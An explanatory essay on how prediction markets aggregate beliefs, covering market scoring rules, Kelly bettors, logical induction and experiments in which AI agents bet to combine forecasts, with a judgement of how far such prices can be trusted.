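# What real prediction markets teach about combining AI reasoners through markets

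## How a prediction market turns bets into a probability

A prediction market trades contracts that pay 1 if a stated event happens and 0 if it does not. A contract's average payout equals the probability of the event, so people read a price of 0.75 as a 75% chance. Economists have studied these markets for decades. More recently, theorists have used the idea to describe how a single mind might form beliefs, most fully in the logical inductor, a sequence of prices on mathematical statements that no fast-running betting strategy can exploit for unlimited gain. Engineers have also started to build small markets in which every trader is an AI agent, hoping that the closing price will be a better answer than any one agent would give. Given what real markets show, how far can anyone trust the price that a group of AI agents produces by betting?

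In this literature, a bounded reasoner is one that has too little time and computing power to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Whether a given 300-digit number is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, but a person working by hand for an afternoon can only estimate the probability that it is. A subagent is one of several AI models, or copies of one model, whose outputs an engineer combines into a single answer.

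### The contract and the order book

*The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) explains that contracts on the large American platforms trade between 0 and 100 cents and settle at 100 if the event happened. Suppose the price is 60 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance of happening expects to make 10 cents per contract and buys. A trader who puts the chance at 50% sells or, equivalently, buys the opposite contract at 40 cents. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the price stops moving when the money on the two sides balances.

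The price balances the money bet on each side, so a trader who is certain but has only twenty dollars moves it less than a half-convinced trader with twenty thousand. Cautious traders also stop buying before the price reaches their own estimate. Lux and Sapozhnikov equate price and probability without qualification, but the price only approximates the probability, and only the record of actual markets can show how closely.

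An exchange such as Kalshi matches buyers with sellers through an order book, which is a running list of offers. One trader may offer to buy 200 contracts at 58 cents while another offers to sell 150 at 61 cents. There is then no single price, so an observer can quote either the midpoint, 59.5 cents, or the price of the last trade, which may be different. The gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell is called the spread. Market makers, the firms or individuals who keep offers open on both sides, earn their income from the spread and need no particular view about the event.

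The spread is narrow on a popular question, but an obscure one may have no offers at all, and then the order book gives no probability. A market among five or ten AI agents is much more like a market on an obscure question.

### A program that always trades

The usual remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. The best-known pricing formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), from the economist Robin Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). Hanson observes that scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for accuracy, elicit good estimates from individuals, while betting markets elicit them from groups. The LMSR acts as a market maker when there are many traders and as a plain scoring rule when there are few. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market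 Design* presents this as the main attraction of the approach.

The program keeps a tally of the contracts it has sold on each outcome, q₁, q₂ and so on, and enters the tally into a cost function:

C(q) = b · ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

A trader who changes the tally from q to q′ pays the difference, C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase of outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

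and the prices of all the outcomes always add up to 1. The number b is the liquidity parameter, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Choosing it well is a problem in its own right when traders are few.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used this formula with groups of AI agents, two outcomes and b = 100. With the same values, the cost function is 100 ln 2, or 69.3, before any contracts are sold, and both prices are 0.50. To move the price of "yes" to 0.60, a trader needs e^(q₁/100) = 1.5, which means buying 100 ln 1.5, or about 40.5, contracts. The cost function rises to 100 ln 2.5, or 91.6, so the trader pays 22.3, roughly 55 cents a contract. If the event happens, the contracts pay 40.5 and the trader makes a profit of 18.2; otherwise the trader loses the 22.3.

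The table shows how far a trader who believes the chance is 60% should push the price, by comparing stopping points that all start from 0.50.

| Price after the trade | Contracts bought | Cost (lost if "no") | Profit if "yes" | Expected profit at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20.1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.50 |
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 2.01 |
| 0.65 | 61.9 | 35.7 | 26.2 | 1.47 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | −0.24 |

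A trader maximizes expected profit by buying until the price equals their own probability. Splitting the purchase into many small ones does not change the total charge, which depends only on where the tally starts and ends.

The market's operator funds those profits. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the operator's loss as b ln(closing price / opening price), using the prices of the winning outcome. In the example, the operator loses the most if the price climbs almost to 1 and the event then happens, which costs 100 ln(1/0.5), or 69.3. For n outcomes that open at equal prices, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the maximum loss as b ln n, a limit that holds even if the traders know the answer in advance. The operator risks a larger loss by opening away from even odds. For instance, opening at 0.10 can cost 230 if the event happens.

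The loss is effectively a fee the operator pays for information. If 0.60 is the right probability and the market closes there, the operator loses 2.01 on average, which is the informed trader's expected profit in the table. In a market of AI agents with invented budgets, the operator loses no real money, but b still determines how far each bet moves the price.

The play-money site Manifold has used another pricing formula, the constant product rule, which *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes. The program holds a reserve of yes contracts and a reserve of no contracts, and every purchase must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged. The price of "yes" is the no reserve divided by the sum of both reserves. With 100 contracts in each reserve, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 costs 22.5 and yields 40.8 contracts, almost the same as under the LMSR,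 but the operator's worst possible loss is 100 instead of 69.3.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The table shows this for the LMSR, which pays each trader the change in a logarithmic score. To compare forecasts, researchers more often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and states r has an expected Brier score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on r, and the first is zero only when r = p, so stating p gives the best expected score.

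Some natural-looking rules fail this test. If the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.70 expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.70 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.00, and so expects to score better by exaggerating.

Because the scoring rule behind an LMSR market is proper, a trader who has ample money, is indifferent to risk and ignores the current price would push the price all the way to their own belief. If every trader did this, the final price would be the last trader's opinion. The price combines information only to the extent that traders run short of money, hold back out of caution, or treat the current price as evidence.

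A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 20 days, 18 of which are rainy, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of which are rainy. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12, and the whole improvement comes from separating the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't.

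The same thing can happen in a market. Automated markets that open at 0.50 and never attract a trade will look perfectly calibrated if half of their questions resolve yes. Good calibration is therefore a reason to take a price at face value, but not evidence that the traders knew much.

### What betting, pooling and debate do with the same answers

Suppose three subagents put the chance of some event at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

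Pooling uses a formula to combine probabilities that agents give without seeing each other's answers. In this example, the mean is 0.70 and the median is 0.60. An agent's past accuracy affects the result only if the engineer adds a weight for it.

Each agent has a budget and trades against the program. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, every agent started with $100. The agents took turns in random order, and each spent a share of its money equal to the gap between its confidence and the current price. Winnings carried over from question to question, so an agent with a good record gained influence without anyone assigning it a weight.

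In a debate, the agents exchange arguments, and then either a judge or the agents themselves choose an answer. If the agent at 0.9 has noticed a fact the others missed, it can tell them, and all three may end up at 0.9. But an agent can also persuade the others of a mistake.

Only pooling gives a result that depends on the three numbers alone. Under the betting rule just described, with b = 100 and a single round of trading, the price ends at 0.66 if the confident agent goes first, because the price is then above the other two agents' figures and they stay out. It ends at 0.69 if the confident agent goes last. Begin and colleagues ran three rounds per question and describe their rule as a heuristic, not the best strategy for an LMSR trader. The theorem about honest reporting applies to a trader who maximises expected profit, and an AI agent told to bet may be doing something else.

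### The human markets

Most of the evidence on how such prices behave comes from four sources. The oldest is the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa opened in 1988 for teaching and research and deliberately kept small.

Manifold started in 2021. When Rasooly and Rozzi studied it, it had around 10,000 active users and hosted more separate markets than any other site. It runs mostly on play money, and new users receive 1,000 units, although it has also offered markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars. The number of traders in an individual market can be modest. *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* had 104 in November 2026.

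Kalshi and Polymarket are far larger and use real money. Kalshi won approval as a federally regulated exchange in 2020 and settles its contracts in dollars. Polymarket launched the same year on a blockchain and later bought a licensed exchange to serve American customers. Their combined monthly volume rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Radde's Pew Research Center analysis, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) gives October 2026 volumes of $98.15 billion for Kalshi and $14.77 billion for Polymarket's American exchange.

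These totals overstate how much money traders staked, because Kalshi's volume counts every contract at the full dollar it might pay, whatever the buyer paid for it. On one Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi recorded $3.01 billion of trading, 38% of it in long-shot parlays (single bets that pay only if several events all happen). Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reports that the stakes behind that 38% came to $4.1 million, which is well under a cent for each dollar of recorded volume. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, estimates that parlays made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in third-quarter volume.

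Trading volume is also concentrated in a few subjects. Sports and parlays accounted for about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, and finance and economics together for less than 1%, according to figures cited in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026). Elections drew $2.7 billion across Kalshi and Polymarket in the 2026 midterm cycle, down from $8.5 billion in 2024, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). Anyone who builds a market of AI agents probably wants to ask obscure or technical questions that few people would ever bet on, and can learn very little from the headline volumes about how prices behave on those questions.

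The mix of traders is also changing. Chernikova reports that institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April, so studies of Kalshi prices from 2024 or 2025 cover a rather different set of traders from today's.

Manifold uses play money, which arguably makes it the closer comparison for AI agents, since an agent has no use for its winnings outside the market, whatever the currency. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) rejects the claim that prediction markets work only because traders risk real money, citing an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago. He is not a neutral source, having made a living from prediction markets for 25 years. Rasooly and Rozzi, who had no such stake, found Manifold's forecasts about as accurate as those of more traditional platforms.

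## The case that a market describes how a limited reasoner should form beliefs

Theorists begin their case for markets with the fact that traders who predict well win money, which gives them more influence over later prices. Under one particular betting rule, each trader's influence grows and shrinks exactly as probability theory prescribes.

### Wealth as a weight

A Kelly bettor stakes the share of their wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of that wealth, which also maximizes its long-run growth rate. A Kelly bettor who puts the probability at p and faces a price of m stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on "yes" if p is above m, and (m − p)/m on "no" if p is below it. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed that when every trader follows this rule, the two sides balance when the price equals the average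 of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

Take two bettors with equal wealth who believe 0.8 and 0.4. The price is 0.60, and the bets go as follows.

| | Bettor who believes 0.8 | Bettor who believes 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth before the bet | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Share of wealth staked | 1/2, on "yes" | 1/3, on "no" |
| Contracts bought | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Wealth if the event happens | 0.667 | 0.333 |
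| Wealth if it doesn't | 0.250 | 0.750 |

We can read each bettor's share of the money as the probability that this bettor is the one to believe. Bayes' law multiplies each share by the probability the bettor gave to what happened, then divides by the total. If the event happens, that gives 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 1/3, the same shares the bets produced. If both bettors keep their beliefs for a second event of the same kind, the price will be 0.67 after a "yes" and 0.50 after a "no".

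The price in a market of Kelly bettors can improve without any bettor changing their beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, drawn at random between 0 and 1, who bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. After 15 rounds, in which the event happened 10 times, bettors whose belief was near 2/3 held most of the money. Wealth was distributed across beliefs in the same way that a Bayesian with no initial opinion would distribute probability after the same 15 observations.

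Bayes' law is the right way to learn if the initial weights were reasonable. A second result needs no such condition. It measures error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Over any run of questions, the market's total log loss L and trader i's total log loss Lᵢ satisfy

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the trader's starting share of the money. The proof is short. After any number of questions, trader i holds wᵢ · e^(L − Lᵢ), and nobody can hold more than all the money, so this is at most 1. With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total is at most ln 100, or 4.6, worse than that of the best of them. Spread over 1,000 questions, that is 0.0046 per question, when a forecaster who always says 50% loses 0.693.

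The inequality holds even if an adversary chooses every outcome, but it compares the market only with its own traders. If all 100 traders make the same mistake, the price will be wrong in the same way. The inequality is also useful only over many questions. On the first question, the weights are the budgets the operator handed out, so a market that runs once with equal budgets gives the plain mean of the traders' forecasts. The derivation also assumes that traders are price-takers, who ignore the effect of their own bets on the price, which is reasonable in a crowd but not when two bettors each hold half the money.

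Cautious bettors often stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. This is the same as betting full Kelly with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the bettor's own belief and m is the market price. For example, a half-Kelly bettor who believes 0.8 at a price of 0.6 bets like a full-Kelly bettor who believes 0.7. Each trader's weight in the price becomes λ times their wealth. In a second simulation, with λ = 0.2, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price kept fluctuating. The price behaved like a frequency of past outcomes in which each outcome loses 4% of its weight every round.

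The rule that Begin and colleagues gave their AI agents resembles fractional Kelly betting, but with a fraction that changes with the price. At a price of 0.60, an agent that believes 0.80 stakes 20% of its money rather than the full Kelly stake of 50%, while an agent that believes 0.40 stakes 20% rather than 33%. Money still moves towards the agents that were right, but not in the proportions given by Bayes' law. Wealth also depends on skill at betting as well as skill at forecasting. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that when only some traders follow the Kelly rule, a Kelly bettor may grow rich at the expense of someone who forecasts better but bets badly, and the price gets worse.

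### How attitudes to risk change the formula

Kelly betting reflects one attitude to risk, in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same to the trader. A trader's attitude to risk can be written as a utility function, which gives the value the trader places on each level of wealth. In *Machine Learning Markets*, Storkey (2011) showed that the same market combines forecasts differently when traders have other utility functions.

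Logarithmic utility produces the wealth-weighted mean of the traders' probabilities, which machine-learning researchers call a mixture of experts. Exponential utility, −e^(−wealth), describes a trader for whom each further gain matters less and each further debt hurts more. It produces the geometric mean of the traders' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, which is a form of what researchers call a product of experts. A product gives much more influence to a trader who is nearly certain. If one trader says 0.99 and an equally rich one says 0.50, the mixture gives 0.745 and the product gives 0.909.

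Exponential utility also makes the size of a trader's bet independent of their wealth. This matters more for the argument, because the market still combines traders' beliefs but no longer gives more influence over the price to those who have been right more often.

A third kind of trader cares only about expected money and can't go into debt, so they spend everything on whichever contract they think is underpriced. Storkey says the resulting price is the wealth-weighted median belief, but that isn't right in general, because "yes" and "no" contracts cost different amounts. At a price of m, traders hold equal numbers of the two contracts only if a share m of the money is on "yes". If three equally rich traders put the probability of "yes" at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the price is 0.70, not the median of 0.80. At 0.80, four-fifths of the money would have to be on "yes", but at most two-thirds would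 be.

Telling an AI agent to bet doesn't determine its utility function, so an engineer can't predict which of these formulas the price will follow.

One advantage of the framework over plain averaging is that traders can specialize. In a market on many related events, a trader can accept the market's prices for everything except the few variables it knows about, and bet only to correct those. If traders have exponential utility, the market combines their corrections by multiplying them, as in a factor graph, a standard kind of probabilistic model. But a complete market needs a contract for every combination of outcomes, which means more than a million contracts for 20 yes-or-no events. Storkey suggests offering one contract per event and passing prices and orders back and forth until they settle. He leaves the question of how traders should acquire their beliefs for future work.

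### Betting on mathematics

A limited reasoner has a harder problem than choosing whom to believe. It can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, and ordinary probability theory assumes that it can. Under that theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give it a probability of 10%, but the theory doesn't allow that answer.

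The best-known argument for the laws of probability concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a reasoner considers fair but that together lose the reasoner money whatever happens. A reasoner whose probabilities obey the laws is safe from them. But a bookmaker can beat a reasoner who isn't logically perfect by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore sets a weaker standard, under which the reasoner may lose some money to clever opponents but must not lose unlimited amounts to any strategy that a fast program can carry out.

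In their market, a share in a mathematical sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. Each day the reasoner states its beliefs by posting a price for every sentence, and it has to buy or sell any amount at that price.

The market receives new information from a deductive process, which is a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner's job is to give theorems high prices long before they appear on the list.

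A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The strategy sets how much of each sentence to buy or sell as a function of all prices so far, including today's. This function must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly.

If traders' orders did not vary continuously with price, there might be no workable price. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price today is below 0.50, and a trader buys it below 0.50 and sells it otherwise. The trader wants to trade at every price, and the trade always makes money. But if a trader's orders vary continuously, and it buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it wants to do neither.

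The definition of exploitation has to cope with the fact that nobody yet knows which unproved sentences are true. Call a world plausible on day n if it labels every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on the list of theorems true. Let Tᵢ be the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, and W(…) the value of a set of holdings in world W. The trader's possible net worths are

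{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose a reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 30, the trader has risked at most 15 dollars. From then on, the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the trader exploits the market. A reasoner who raises the price to 1 soon after the proof appears loses some money but avoids being exploited.

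Traders can also profit from sentences that have no proof. Suppose the list comes to include "φ or ψ", although neither φ nor ψ has been proved. A trader who bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10 in every plausible world. This trader needn't have an opinion about φ or even know what it means. One of the main lessons Garrabrant and colleagues draw from their work is that a trader can contribute a single small piece of knowledge about how sentences are related. An agent in an averaging scheme can't do this, because it must state a probability for the sentence itself.

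### Building the prices

To show that such a market exists, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that computes one out of three parts.

TradingFirm goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders and adds one each day. It runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and gives the copy of trader k with budget c a weight of 2^−(k+c). A second part, Budgeter, shrinks each copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world. TradingFirm then sums the weighted orders into one strategy.

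MarketMaker takes the firm's combined strategy as input before it sets any price. It then searches for prices that would stay the same under a rule that raises a price if the firm would buy and lowers it if the firm would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. If the firm would buy 0.7 − m shares of a sentence at price m, that price is 0.70. Such prices exist even with millions of sentences and strategies that depend on one another, because Brouwer's theorem shows that every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point. At these prices the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at 1 or sells it at 0, so it can't make a profit. Because the program has to work with fractions, it finds approximate prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, which keeps the firm's total gain below 1.

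It follows that no trader can exploit the market. If a trader did, at least one of its budgeted copies would make unlimited gains. All the other copies together can lose at most 2 after weighting, so the firm would also make unlimited gains, which contradicts the fact that it gains less than 1.

The operator of Hanson's automated market maker can't know who will trade, so they have to accept a possible loss that depends on b. MarketMaker limits its losses by reading every strategy first, which no real exchange can do. Even so, its protection against any one trader can be weak. By the same bookkeeping, the twentieth trader on the list, risking 10 dollars, could win up to 3 × 2³⁰ dollars, or about 3.2 billion, before the proof rules out further gains.

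### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from the single requirement that no fast trader can exploit the prices. Their proofs show that if one of these properties failed, such a trader could exploit the prices.

The simplest example is the proof that the price of every sentence eventually converges. If some price fell below 0.45 and rose above 0.55 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share when it was low and sell it when it was high, making at least 10 cents each time. This strategy needs two changes to be legitimate. First, orders must vary continuously with the price, so the trader has to phase them in, starting to buy at 0.475 and finishing at 0.45. That reduces the guaranteed profit to 5 cents a cycle. Second, the trader must never hold more than one share. A trader who bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and then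 1,000 would profit from every cycle but take unlimited risks, which doesn't count as exploiting the market. With both changes, the possible loss stays below a dollar while the gains grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices must converge.

A more striking theorem is that prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a fast program prints one theorem a day, and the proofs are so long that the deductive process falls further behind. The price of the nth theorem on day n still tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. Similarly, if no fast method predicts remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.10 for those digits.

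The calibration theorem applies to any list of sentences that a fast program can generate, provided each has a proof or a disproof. It concerns the price of the nth sentence on day n. Suppose this price lands between 0.75 and 0.85 infinitely often, and consider the running share of sentences priced in that band that are true. If the share converges, its limit is between 0.75 and 0.85. If it doesn't, it keeps returning arbitrarily close to some figure in the band. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the error on any particular day.

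When questions are correlated, a sensible reasoner can look badly calibrated almost all the time. For example, sentences might come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a group are true or all are false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can compute in time. The best anyone can do is price every sentence at 0.50. Yet after a group of 1,000 true sentences, at least 90% of the list so far is true, and if the next 10,000 are false, the share drops to 10% or less.

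Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for questions with good feedback. If a fast program can find out how the earlier questions turned out before the reasoner has to price the next one, the average gap between price and truth shrinks to zero. This is probably the most relevant theorem for market designers, since it is a reason to choose questions that resolve quickly, one after another. But it puts no limit on how long the gap takes to become small.

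### Hypotheses that bid for control

A logical inductor forms beliefs but makes no decisions. Decisions add a problem familiar from real decision markets, which is that nobody sees what reward the rejected options would have brought. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, adapt the market to this case by replacing traders with hypotheses. A hypothesis is a fast program that takes the available options as input, recommends one, and promises a reward between 0 and 1 for taking it.

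The agent also estimates its reward each round, and Oesterheld and colleagues call it rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent may ignore it only if it has followed the hypothesis's recommendations again and again and the total shortfall between predicted and actual rewards has grown without limit.

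An auction produces an agent of this kind. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid, and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that delivers what it promises breaks even, while one that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it bids 0.9 and wins, and soon can't afford to win.

Without new money, an unlucky start could shut a good hypothesis out of the bidding for ever, so every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited sum over time, so one that keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects can eventually afford to win, and the agent then tests its advice. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which limits how much the agent can overestimate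 its rewards on average. With this formula, the allowances over the first 1,000 rounds total about 12.3, so the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

Betting on digits of π shows how the two conditions combine. In round t, the agent chooses between a sure payment of xₜ and a payment equal to the binary digit of π in position 2ᵗ. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit. But by round 100, the digit is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ places into the expansion, so computing it is impractical.

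One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises xₜ. Following it always earns xₜ, so the agent can't go on estimating less than that. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If no fast program can predict these digits, following this hypothesis earns 0.50 on average, which is more than it promises, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.49 either. Further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this minimum towards 0.50. The agent's estimate must therefore approach or exceed the larger of xₜ and 0.50, and the agent must earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when xₜ is below 0.50 and the sure payment when xₜ is above 0.50, apart from exceptions that become ever rarer. The agent learns this from the rewards, without computing any digits in advance.

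### What the theorists concede, and what critics add

The theorists present all of this as theory rather than as a working tool. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently because it tries every fast strategy by brute force. Users can't direct it to a particular question, and it has no way to select what to compute next.

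Some of a logical inductor's slowness is unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives the time a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a provable sentence. With such a formula, anyone could decide whether a sentence has a proof by waiting that long and checking the price, since a low price would mean there is no proof. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for every sentence of arithmetic.

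"Logical Induction" compares its method to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. No computer can run Solomonoff's ideal method, but its basic idea, to consult many experts and reward the accurate ones, is common in practical machine learning. The comparison is fair. Logical induction likewise suggests to engineers that the general approach is sound, but it doesn't show that ten AI agents trading for three rounds will come anywhere near the ideal.

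The auction also has limits. Oesterheld and colleagues guarantee good behaviour only in the long run, and their agent needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates. The agent is also designed to seek the best reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds, which seriously limits it as a model of planning. If a hypothesis recommends ten rounds of study in order to do better in the next thousand, it can't promise any immediate reward, so any rival that promises even a small one will outbid it in those ten rounds.

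Oesterheld and colleagues, citing Garrabrant, argue that a reasoner can't get round this problem by using a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected value. The reasoner would need reliable beliefs about what would happen if it took an option it is going to reject. Adding random choices would help, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to act at random.

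Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object to logical induction on other grounds. They say it ignores the link between a general claim and its instances, such as the link between "some number has this property" and "7 has this property". It also takes a set of axioms as given and can't explain why anyone should trust them. Ideally, they argue, the explanation would be that the axioms make money on the market. They also say the method doesn't extend readily beyond formal logic. This objection seems overstated, since Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the method's sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image. But predicting pixels is very different from judging open-ended claims about the world, which may have no date on which anyone can check them.

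### The assumptions behind the case

Taken together, these results show that a market can be an excellent way for a limited reasoner to form beliefs, on six assumptions.

1. Every efficient strategy is present. A logical inductor's guarantees depend on a list that contains every polynomial-time trader, and a market of Kelly bettors is only sure to come close to the best trader it has. A market made of ten copies of one AI model lacks every strategy that the model wouldn't think of.

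2. The market maker trades any amount at the posted price. Logical inductors do this by definition, and Kelly bettors act as if their own orders had no effect. Under the LMSR each purchase moves the price, so a trader earns less from correcting an error than the theory supposes.

3. Trading is free. None of the models includes a fee, a spread, or a charge for the computing time it takes to find a good bet. If a trade costs 2 cents a contract, nobody has a reason to correct an error of 1 cent.

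4. Wealth follows accuracy. This holds exactly when everyone bets by the Kelly rule and keeps their winnings from one question to the next. It fails if bets don't depend on wealth, if good forecasters bet badly, or if the operator resets the budgets after every question.

5. Settlement is reliable. The deductive process never announces a falsehood and never withdraws a theorem. A wrong settlement in a real market pays the traders who were mistaken, and gives them more influence over the next price.

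6. There is unlimited time. Most of the theorems describe what happens in the limit, and for logical inductors no computable formula gives the waiting time. A market of AI agents may close after a few rounds of trading.

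## The case for making AI agents bet

Engineers build markets out of AI agents for practical reasons. An agent that must stake something on its answer has a reason not to bluff. Money moves towards agents that have been right, so nobody has to decide in advance how much each one should count. An agent that knows nothing about a question can stay out. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general argument in 1945: prices let people use scattered knowledge that no central planner could collect. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) bases a system of AI agents with no central controller on this idea.

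### Stakes and confidence

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure the model is. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether betting an invented currency would help. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three other models predicted whether each answer would be correct. In half of the runs, the predicting models answered only yes or no. In the other half, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, and were told to finish with as many coins as possible.

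Larger bets were right more often. Predictions backed by 1,000 coins or fewer were right 74% of the time, while those backed by 40,000 or more were right in 168 of 170 cases. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Todasco concludes that betting made the models' confidence visible rather than making them smarter. But the predictors were never asked to state their confidence as a percentage, so the experiment can't show whether betting revealed it any better than asking for a number would have.

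The betting models also improved faster, gaining 12.0 percentage points over four rounds compared with 2.9 for the models that didn't bet, although the betting models started 4.1 points lower. Much of what they had to learn was simple. Two of the six answering models were weak, and always predicting failure for those two and success for the other four would have been right 86.2% of the time.

Betting on football gave less consistent results. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), the correlation between a model's stake and its stated confidence was 0.85 for Grok, just over 0.5 for Gemini and ChatGPT, and −0.20 for Claude. Claude bet most on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. This can be a reasonable strategy. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor who gives an outcome a 40% chance at a price of 0.25 should stake 20%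 of its wealth, but one who gives an outcome an 80% chance at a price of 0.78 should stake only 9%. But Claude's bets against the market lost money, and it was the only model to finish with a loss. Anyone who treated its large stakes as a sign of knowledge would have given the most weight to its worst judgements. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) proposes that agents learn from past payouts how much to stake.

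### Influence without a designer

The best-informed agent ends up with most of the money when the differences in information are large and constant. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, gave three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. One copy saw the value exactly, another saw it through a sensor that was wrong 10% of the time, and the third through a sensor that was wrong 25% of the time. In each round, the agents that bet correctly split the pool in proportion to their bets. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs, although Qian writes four of the five in the abstract.

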